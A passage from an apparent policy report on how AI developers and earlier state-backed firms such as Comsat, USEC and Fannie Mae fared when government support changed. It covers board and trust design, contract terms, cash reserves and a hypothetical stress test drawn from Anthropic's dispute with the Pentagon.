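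The Act did not specify whom the president's directors should represent, a gap that the legal scholar Herman Schwartz examined in *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation* (1965). These directors had no veto and no duties separate from those of the other directors. A government that wants a director to protect a public interest has to define that interest and give the director some power to act on it.

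Comsat's main privilege was that other American companies had to go through it to use Intelsat, a satellite system owned by many governments and their telephone companies. By the 1990s, private satellites and fibre-optic cables offered alternatives. A 1999 U.S. Senate report concluded that no competitor should still have the advantages of an intergovernmental system.

The defence company Lockheed Martin had offered to buy Comsat the year before, but the 1962 Act limited how much of the stock a communications company could own. So Lockheed Martin first offered $45.50 a share in cash for up to 49% of the company, as the aerospace reporter Graham Warwick explained at the time. It could exchange its own shares for the rest only if Congress changed the law.

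Congress did so in March 2000. The same law ended the statutory rules on Comsat's board, including the seats for the president's appointees, on 17 March, according to a note in the US Code published by govinfo. Lockheed completed the purchase that August. The exchange for the remaining 51% was worth about $790 million, according to Marine Link's *Lockheed Martin, Comsat Combination Completed* (2000), compared with the $1.4 billion Warwick had reported in 1998. Lockheed's share price had fallen during the wait. The total price was $2 billion, so stockholders received over a third less per share in the second step than in the first.

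The statute had protected Comsat from a takeover for as long as Congress wanted. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Lockheed expected to lay off only 40 to 50 of the new venture's 2,200 workers. Lockheed soon gave up the business, however. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2002) approved its purchase of Comsat's satellite services business in October 2002. American customers could still use the satellites, but Comsat, which Congress had created to provide them, no longer existed.

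### USEC

USEC enriched uranium for nuclear power plants. Congress created it in 1992 as a government corporation with five directors appointed by the president. It took over the Energy Department's enrichment business the next year and leased two large plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. It also became the government's agent for buying fuel uranium diluted from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons material.

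The government sold all its shares in USEC to the public in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion from the privatisation. Stockholders then elected the board. For three years, the law barred any person from acquiring more than 10% of the votes. USEC also promised the Treasury that it would keep both plants open until 2005 unless, among other exceptions, it lost its investment-grade credit rating. It lost that rating in February 2000. In June the board voted to close the Portsmouth plant, and enrichment there ended in May 2001.

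That exception released USEC from its promise when the public most needed it, because a company in financial distress had more reason to close a plant than a healthy one. An AI developer that promises to maintain its safety staff or keep a model available could negotiate a similar exception, so an official should check what would end such a promise.

The Russian agreement created another conflict. The United States wanted to remove as much weapons uranium from Russia as possible, but those imports competed with the output of USEC's own plants. Joseph Stiglitz, who had opposed privatisation while chairing President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that a profit-seeking company would have the wrong incentives for this work. In 1999 USEC considered resigning as the government's agent because it was paying more for the Russian uranium than it could sell it for. The conflict gave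 USEC bargaining power, but the company stayed and the programme was completed in 2013.

After privatisation, USEC still needed state support to replace its ageing plants. In 2008 it applied for a $2 billion federal loan guarantee to build a more efficient centrifuge plant, but the Energy Department asked it to withdraw the application in 2009 because the technology was not ready. The department did pay for research, including up to $280 million under a 2012 agreement. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in May 2013, received the last Russian shipment that December and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014.

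It emerged six months later as Centrus Energy. The old stockholders kept 5% of the new shares, while creditors and business partners took the rest. In 2019 the Energy Department gave Centrus a contract worth about $115 million to demonstrate centrifuges that could make a more highly enriched fuel. The government had spent years trying to leave the enrichment business, but it still wanted an American supplier.

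### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, which gives the banks money to lend again. They keep some loans and package others into securities whose payments they guarantee. Fannie Mae began as a government agency in 1938, and Congress turned it into a stockholder-owned company in 1968. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 and opened it fully to private investors in 1989.

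Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's charters exempted them from state and local income taxes and allowed the Treasury to lend each of them up to $2.25 billion. Investors also believed the government would rescue them, although it did not legally guarantee their debts, so they could borrow more cheaply than other financial companies. The Congressional Budget Office valued the federal subsidy to the two companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks at $13.6 billion for 2000.

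In return, the companies had to stay in the mortgage market and meet goals for lending to poorer households. Stockholders elected 13 of the 18 directors at each company, and the president appointed the other five. The appointees owed the company the same duties as the elected directors did. Both companies had accounting scandals despite having these appointees on their boards. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008, when it created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

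House prices were falling, and the companies held too little capital to cover their losses. On 6 September 2008 the new agency put both into conservatorship, a legal arrangement that gave it the powers of their stockholders, directors and officers. It replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised. In return it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for almost nothing. Fannie Mae's share price fell about 90% on the next trading day.

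Both boards had consented to the takeover. The July law protected directors from stockholder lawsuits if they agreed in good faith, which removed one reason to resist. A board that refuses a government demand may worry about being sued for the losses that follow. By protecting only directors who agree, Congress can influence a board's decision without taking any seats on it.

The companies eventually drew about $191 billion from the Treasury. In 2012 the government changed the terms so that they paid it nearly all of their profits, and by the end of 2018 they had paid about $292 billion without reducing the amount they formally owed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the 2012 change was within the agency's powers. Ten years after the takeover, both companies still dominated the US mortgage market and remained in conservatorship.

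The rescue was defensible, because the collapse of two companies that owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages would have worsened a financial crisis. But it shows how far a state may go when it depends on a company, since the government kept the mortgage business running while removing the stockholders' control over it.

### South Korea's national AI models

South Korea launched a programme in June 2025 to develop domestic models that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The plan was to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*.

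The first budget was about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million). Each team received 2.8 billion won for data and access to a shared data collection, according to Inven Global. The government also paid for computing chips for three teams. Naver Cloud and SK Telecom received none that year because they were renting chips to the programme, which made them suppliers to their competitors.

The ministry attached its conditions to the models, which teams had to train from scratch and release openly, and took no shares or board seats. Reviewers gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. Safety was not a separate category, though experts may have considered it. The application guidelines also allowed the government to adjust or suspend support if its budget changed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

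In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It said Naver Cloud had broken the rule on training from scratch by adapting existing foreign models (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). It did not publish NC AI's scores. Both teams could apply for a vacant place, but neither did. An industry insider quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) thought many companies saw too little to gain to justify the risk. The place went to Motif Technologies, a small startup.

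Motif remained in the national AI model project until August. Its model scored 47 on an international index of AI performance, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's, but Motif came last overall. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company asked the ministry for detailed scores and criteria. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation. The index runs to 100 but counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, so a 16-point lead would shrink to four by simple proportion.

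Motif's stronger complaint concerned the experts and users, who preferred other models. The ministry would not publish each team's marks, arguing that people might misread them and harm the company. According to the ministry's answers in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), the best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the experts' scores and five in the users'. A developer that loses support by such a narrow margin cannot tell what it should have done differently.

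Each remaining team got about 1,000 chips for the next six months, at a rental value of some 40 billion won, or $30 million. The companies that missed out went in different directions:

- **Motif** said it would not return whatever the ministry decided, according to Segye Ilbo's *글로벌 벤치마크 1위하고 탈락한 모티프, 독파모 평가 이의제기*. Nvidia announced plans to invest in it in November.
- **Naver** sold 4.13% of its shares to Nvidia for $1 billion, also in November. The Korea Times' *Nvidia finalizes payment of $1 bil., acquires over 4% stake in Naver* (2026) connects the money to data centres, not models.
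- **NC AI** found other state work. It formed a group of 53 companies and institutes to bid for a robotics project, and in September it joined a five-year programme worth 1.4 trillion won in total, as 문 (2026), in *NC AI, '1조4131억원 규모' 피지컬 AI 국가 프로젝트 참여*, reports. It also won a defence project with Hyundai Rotem.

Motif's case is the most encouraging for a developer that fears losing support, because temporary state support left it with a model that attracted interest from a private investor. Nvidia first contacted Motif in July, before the company was eliminated, after seeing a preview of the model it had built during the programme. Motif's chief executive told 서 (2026, *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출*) that the company still had 14 people developing models, as many as before. But Nvidia had not completed the investment by then, and Motif could become dependent on an investor that also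 makes the chips it needs.

The state's programme favoured open models, and Motif's licence allows free commercial use. The telephone company KT therefore sells access to Motif's model and owes Motif nothing. Now that Motif no longer needs the state's chips, it plans stricter terms for its next model.

The teams still in the competition may not receive all the support they competed for. In October the ministry announced a separate programme of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to start in March 2027. It will buy equity in companies instead of lending them chips, and the companies must raise matching private money (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The ministry will still choose two finalists in February, but the vice minister said he had not decided whether they would receive the help first planned (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).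 The state may therefore become a shareholder in the finalists before it lends them chips for a second year.

### What survived

In the three American cases, the government cared more about the service than about the company or its owners. Intelsat kept Comsat's satellite business running, the mortgage companies kept guaranteeing loans, and the Energy Department paid Centrus to rebuild an American source of enriched uranium. Stockholders in Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and USEC did badly. A government that cannot do without a company has a motive to take it over, so being hard to replace may protect an AI developer's models and staff without protecting the trust, board or nonprofit that controls them.

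Directors with government connections did not prevent any of these changes. Congress also abolished the board seats that the president filled at Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Stockholders and lenders who had treated those seats as a sign of lasting official support were relying on something Congress could withdraw.

The Korean government had far less influence over the governance of the companies it supported, because it gave them less and never asked for control. Naver had a large business of its own and could easily decline a second chance. Even Motif, with 31 employees, refused to continue on terms it thought unfair.

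### How frontier developers differ

Like frontier AI developers, USEC and Fannie Mae had large private markets. USEC sold its fuel to electricity companies, and Fannie Mae earned its money from private mortgages. But both depended on the state for what made them competitive. USEC relied on inherited plants and Russian uranium, and Fannie Mae relied on cheap borrowing. Revenue from private customers protects a company against losing state support only if those customers would still buy from it without that support.

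Anthropic and OpenAI do better on that test. Companies buy their models because the models are useful, not because a statute gives the developers a monopoly or the Treasury backs their debts. They are more exposed to changes in export controls and other government permissions.

Frontier developers could also, in principle, be based in any of several countries. Congress had tied Comsat and the mortgage companies to the United States through their charters, and USEC would have lost its nuclear licences under foreign control. An AI company can open its next laboratory or data centre in another country, and states that want a domestic AI industry might compete to host it. South Korea's new programme shows how much one such state will offer. Export controls make moving an existing company much harder, so the threat to expand abroad is more credible than the threat to leave.

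No US statute created Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, which makes these formal structures safer from sudden change than Comsat's board rules were. Congress abolished those rules by deleting a section of the company's founding law. To abolish the trust or the nonprofit, it would have to regulate a whole class of companies or single one out, and the company could challenge that in court.

A few well-known cases cannot show how often companies survive a loss of state support. Failures and rescues attract more attention than uneventful changes, so the American cases probably make the danger look greater than it is. Each company also had other problems. Cables and competing satellites would have hurt Comsat even if Congress had left its privileges alone. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan reduced demand for USEC's uranium. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the losses came first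 and caused the takeover. To estimate the odds, researchers would need a list of all companies that lost similar support, including the ones nobody wrote about, and a comparison with companies that kept it.

Including Sallie Mae, the student loan company, would have made the selection look more hopeful. Congress created it in 1972, and the president appointed seven of its 21 directors. In 1996 Congress let it become an ordinary company and gave it until 2008 to close the part that held the federal charter. Sallie Mae did so in 2004, with its business intact. It still made most of its loans under a federal guarantee, which Congress ended for new loans in 2010. The company survived that too, and split in two in 2014.

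## Designing a governance structure for a change in state support

Sallie Mae had twelve years to give up its federal charter, but Anthropic had three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and the president's order, and no warning before the June export restrictions. A board therefore has to settle most questions about state support in advance, including how much to sell to a state and through which company, who approves the contracts, what terms to insist on, and how to pay the bills if the state withdraws its support.

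### How much to sell, and through which company

A board could cap the share of revenue that the company accepts from one state, though no frontier developer has announced such a cap. The international ethics code for auditors has a similar rule. If a listed client pays more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the code requires an extra review, and after five such years the firm normally has to give up the client.

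A cap on the state's share of revenue keeps a company from hiring and building around one customer, so fewer managers' jobs depend on pleasing it. But the company loses sales, probably to a competitor. A cap also does not protect against the largest risks. Anthropic could have met a cap of 1% and would still have lost access to its best models in June. The state's share also rises when private sales fall, so a strict cap would make a company turn away a paying customer during a downturn. A board would do better to treat the threshold as a reason for a review, as auditors do, and to count sales through partners toward it.

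A separate subsidiary for government work, like OpenAI's and Google's, can hold the security clearances and implement any measures needed to mitigate foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), though the parent then sees less of how the government uses its models. The parent pays for duplicate staff while the subsidiary operates, but if the contracts end, it can close the subsidiary without changing its own governance.

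A subsidiary gives little protection against a government that wants to exclude the whole group. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth's letter designating Anthropic also covered its subsidiaries and affiliates, so Anthropic would not have avoided the designation by moving its Pentagon work into a subsidiary. A board can at least check that no loan or commercial contract lets the other party withdraw if the subsidiary loses its government business.

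### Who approves a contract, and what the charter forbids

A company could require its safety committee or trust to approve every state contract that changes the limits on how its models are used. Members gain less from the sale than the managers who negotiated it, and officials could no longer win a concession from the chief executive alone. But approval takes time, and members without security clearances may have to judge a contract without reading its most important part. Managers could also avoid the rule by making small amendments or by letting a partner take the contract, so the rule should cover both.

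No frontier developer has said that its safety body must approve state contracts. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later Axon announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but those members could not use the same form of pressure again.

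A company can also write limits on use into its corporate charter. Executives can quickly rewrite a usage policy, but changing a Delaware charter normally requires votes by both the board and the stockholders. Such limits can strengthen the company in negotiations, because officials gain little by pressing an executive who has no power to concede.

The disadvantage of a charter that bans autonomous weapons is that it could be slow to change, and Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. Founders with most of the votes, however, might change it too easily. Delaware law also does not void a contract merely because the charter forbade it, although a stockholder can ask a court to stop the company from performing the contract.

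A government may give limits in a company's charter no more weight than limits in its usage policy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a refusal to recognise any private policy that overrides the state's own view of what is lawful. No frontier developer has publicly announced a charter that names forbidden uses. A sensible charter of this kind would forbid very few uses, allow exceptions if the board and the safety body both agreed, and set a date for reviewing the list.

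### Leaving a contract, and publishing it

A wind-down clause could let either side end a contract with six months' notice. During that time, the customer could keep using its current version of the model for existing purposes, and the company would help it switch to another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon this kind of help if it preferred to replace Claude. After the break, Trump and Hegseth each allowed up to six months for the change, about as much time as such a clause would have given the military.

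The company might have to spend those months serving a customer whose conduct it objects to, so the clause should exclude new uses. The company would also need a negotiated agreement, since ordinary federal terms allow only the government to terminate for convenience. The clause would bind only the agency that signed it, so the Commerce Department could still restrict the company's exports immediately.

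Publishing a contract's terms lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Critics noticed the gap in OpenAI's surveillance wording because the company had released it, and OpenAI got better wording within days. But publication also shows competitors what the customer will accept, and officials may resent a public argument. A company can also mislead readers by releasing only the reassuring parts. The company should agree with the customer on what it may publish before it signs, while the customer still wants something from it. Even for secret work, this could include the contract's existence, which of the company's standard limits the contract changed, and which body approved it.

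### Cash and a second country

A company with more cash can refuse a government demand for longer. thezvi calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and had spent very little of it. A company should raise this money before a dispute starts. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, expected the government's actions to weaken investors' confidence and make raising new funds more expensive.

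A company can't spend its reserves on chips or researchers and still hold them, so a cautious company may fall behind its competitors. It may also need the reserves for longer than it expects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". Anthropic won in California in August, but the exclusion from defence work continued under the other statute.

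Operating under a second state could give a company another source of licences, as well as staff and data centres outside its home government's direct reach. It would also expose the company to another government's demands and could complicate a clearance at home. The second state may not help much if it gives in to foreign pressure over licences. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has never sold its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, because the Dutch government withheld a licence after pressure from Washington.

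An office abroad that only sells an American model would still depend on American permission. A laboratory that trained its own models abroad would be more useful, but it would take years to build and might need a US licence to receive the parent's technology. It could also remain under its American parent's control, as London-based Google DeepMind does.

### A stress test

Calder AI, a hypothetical developer, has annual sales of $12 billion. It makes 8% of its sales directly to its home government, 25% through partners that are contractors to that government, 40% abroad under a single export licence, and the remaining 27% to private customers at home.

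Calder spends $900 million a month and has $3 billion in cash. Each dollar of lost sales cuts its costs by 20 cents, mostly in computing. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that sales are otherwise steady and that Calder finds no new customers during the year.

Calder has seven directors, four of them chosen by a trust. Its safety committee must approve state contracts and model releases. The government wants to use Calder's models for every lawful purpose, including a form of surveillance that the committee has ruled out, and it withdraws its support when Calder refuses.

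| What the state withdraws | Revenue lost over 12 months | Cash after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $4.2 billion |
| Its own contracts | $0.96 billion | $3.4 billion |
| All sales through partners | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| The export licence | $4.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| All three | $8.76 billion | None left after about six months |

If Calder loses the government's own contracts, its monthly revenue falls by $80 million and its costs by $16 million, so its monthly surplus falls from $100 million to $36 million. The safety committee can still refuse the demand, because Calder remains profitable and the other directors have little financial reason to overrule the committee. A 10% cap on state revenue would have made no difference, because the government's share was only 8%.

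How much Calder loses in sales through partners depends on how much of their work with Calder the government makes them give up. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers thought the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. If a fifth of Calder's partner sales are for government work, a similarly limited exclusion would cost it $600 million a year. If the partners cut all ties, Calder would start losing $100 million a month and could keep operating for 30 months.

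The committee can still refuse, but it has no power over the partners. They and the stockholders may urge the board to settle. The trust then matters because it can keep a majority of directors in office while they support the committee.

If Calder lost its export licence, and with it its foreign sales, it would lose $220 million a month and run out of money in under 14 months. The committee, the board and the trust could all still formally refuse, but the directors would have to find new money or dismiss staff long before the money ran out. The trust could replace directors who wanted to give in, but that would not bring in any money. Whether Calder could keep refusing would depend on its lenders and investors.

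Calder would fare much worse if it could not tell foreign users from domestic ones and had to shut down for everybody, as Anthropic did with two models. A complete shutdown would cost Calder as much revenue in 29 days as losing the government's contracts would in a year, and its cash would last just over four months. Checking who its users are could therefore protect Calder more cheaply than a larger reserve. The checks would intrude on customers' privacy and would have to cover nationality as well as location to satisfy an order like the one in June.

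To survive two years without foreign sales, Calder would need about $5.3 billion in cash, $2.3 billion more than it has. If a second state could license a third of those sales, the existing $3 billion would last 26 months. This assumes the home government could not block the second state's licence, and that assumption is doubtful for a model trained at home.

The test leaves out private customers who might leave just because they are nervous. In March, Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon contracts, but "multiple billions" in total revenue. Even $2 billion would be about 13 times the loss from the contracts. The Standard reports that one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute, and that talks over about $180 million in business with financial institutions were in trouble. If a tenth of Calder's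 domestic private customers left, it would lose another $324 million a year. Anthropic made its forecasts before the injunction, to persuade a court, so they belong at the pessimistic end of a board's estimates.

### Governance maps and decision registers

A stress test needs a reliable account of who can refuse, but companies rarely publish one. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose two documents that a developer could publish without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

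A governance map would list important decisions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a powerful model, along with who can stop each one, who can overrule that person, and which body must be told of an overruling. The company would also keep a decision register and open an entry for each decision before acting on it. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would read the full entry.

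Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under observation. A company that has never stopped anything can say so, but an answer that otherwise lacks any of these elements counts as a non-answer. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how many the company stopped.

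Anthropic is a good test case because much of its governance structure is public. The map below covers decisions that would matter in a dispute with a state.

| Decision | Who can say no | Who can overrule them | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a state's terms | The chief executive, who announced the February refusal | The board | Whether the board voted or the trustees took part |
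| Keep the chief executive | The board | The Trust, but only by changing directors | Whether the Trust has ever considered it |
| Choose the Trust's directors | The Trust for three seats; the Trust and the nominating committee for the fourth | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Whether they have ever disagreed |

The structure in the last row is weaker than its seat count suggests. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust cannot appoint or remove its fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The Trust therefore controls only three of the seven seats on its own. If the founders wanted to accept a government's demand and the trustees did not, the outcome could depend on who held the fourth seat.

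Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms meets part of the standard because it has a named person, Amodei, and a date, 26 February. But Anthropic has not published how many state contracts anyone challenged or changed, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this a non-answer. The Trust meets less of the standard. Its members are public and include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it said the Trust works to hold the company to its mission, but it did not name a decision that the Trust had stopped.

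A register entry would also have recorded how Anthropic reached its decision. The emails between Amodei and Michael, made public through the lawsuit, show what the two sides offered each other, but the court's account does not show who inside Anthropic, if anyone, argued for accepting the terms.

These documents carry risks for the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a map shows outsiders where to apply pressure, and an official could use Anthropic's map to work out which founders to persuade. A register of ignored warnings would be useful evidence for an attorney general, so lawyers may advise managers to write vague entries. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the idea. The paper's fifty historical examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, illustrate the principle but do not show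 that it would work for AI.

The proposal applies to governments too. A defence ministry would keep a register for every programme that uses frontier AI. It could keep the contents secret but would have to disclose that the register exists. Legislators could require this when they approve the budget. In a dispute like Anthropic's, the public would know which official had demanded a change and who had objected.

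### The state's case for replaceable suppliers

Wei and Shu propose making the state less dependent on a supplier without changing the supplier's governance. The state would own the software through which it uses AI models, so that it could replace the models. Before buying, a military would ask whether its mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

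To pass this test, the military would convert every model's output into a common format, so that its other software did not depend on one company's product. It would secure the right to return to an older version of a model, and plan how to work with reduced capability if no suitable model were available. Wei and Shu also warn that officers may gradually adapt their procedures to whatever a supplier's model does well or refuses to do, until the company's policy shapes military practice without anyone having decided that it should.

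Some defence contractors already spread their risk across suppliers. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Fortune. The Pentagon was less prepared. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

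A second supplier costs money even when the military rarely uses it, because officials still have to test its models and train staff on them. Two models that share a common format can also differ in how well they do the same task. These drawbacks are modest compared with losing an important system in a crisis, and having a second supplier avoids the need to force a company to change its product.

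If the state can replace a developer, the developer has less bargaining power, but the state also loses its best reason for compelling the developer to supply it. A company that wants to keep its limits should therefore support common formats and help the state test competing models, even though this makes the contract easier to lose.

### The democratic objection

Making suppliers replaceable would not satisfy everyone who thinks Anthropic overstepped. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". When the appeals court upheld the designation, Emil Michael welcomed the idea that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

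Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's founders. A limit in a company's charter could also outlast the government that prompted it and restrict a later one with different policies. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might object if another company refused, on political grounds, to let a public health agency use its model for vaccination campaigns.

The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a business that sells to the military and presents itself as indispensable should not then decide when the country can use its technology.

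The company can reply that refusing a sale is different from governing the customer, and that an elected government's authority over its own army does not automatically extend to everyone who could sell to it. If Anthropic declines to supply a model for domestic surveillance, the government can still buy another model, build its own or ask Congress for a law that compels companies to help. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

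This reply also assumes that the company is free to refuse. If the state can respond to a refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk, and the company can lose much of its other business as a result, the state has gained a power to compel supply that Congress never openly debated.

The reply is most convincing before the company has sold anything. Once the military relies on a model, a restriction can affect an operation already under way. The appeals court cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Even a misunderstanding like this can make a commander doubt that the system will be available.

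The argument that the state can buy elsewhere is weakest when only one supplier has the capability, because that supplier's refusal then decides what the state can do. Anthropic was close to that position while Claude was the only model in the classified cloud. By late February it no longer was, because xAI had agreed to supply classified systems and OpenAI was about to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, which undermines his claim that the company held a veto, though switching still took time.

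A sole supplier can reasonably keep its limits on use if it disclosed them before the first sale and gives the state enough time to find a replacement. It has a much weaker case for adding a limit later or leaving at short notice. If the state cannot wait, it can ask Congress for a narrow law that compels supply, requires payment to the company and allows a court to review the order. Elected representatives would then have to vote on the specific use the company refused.
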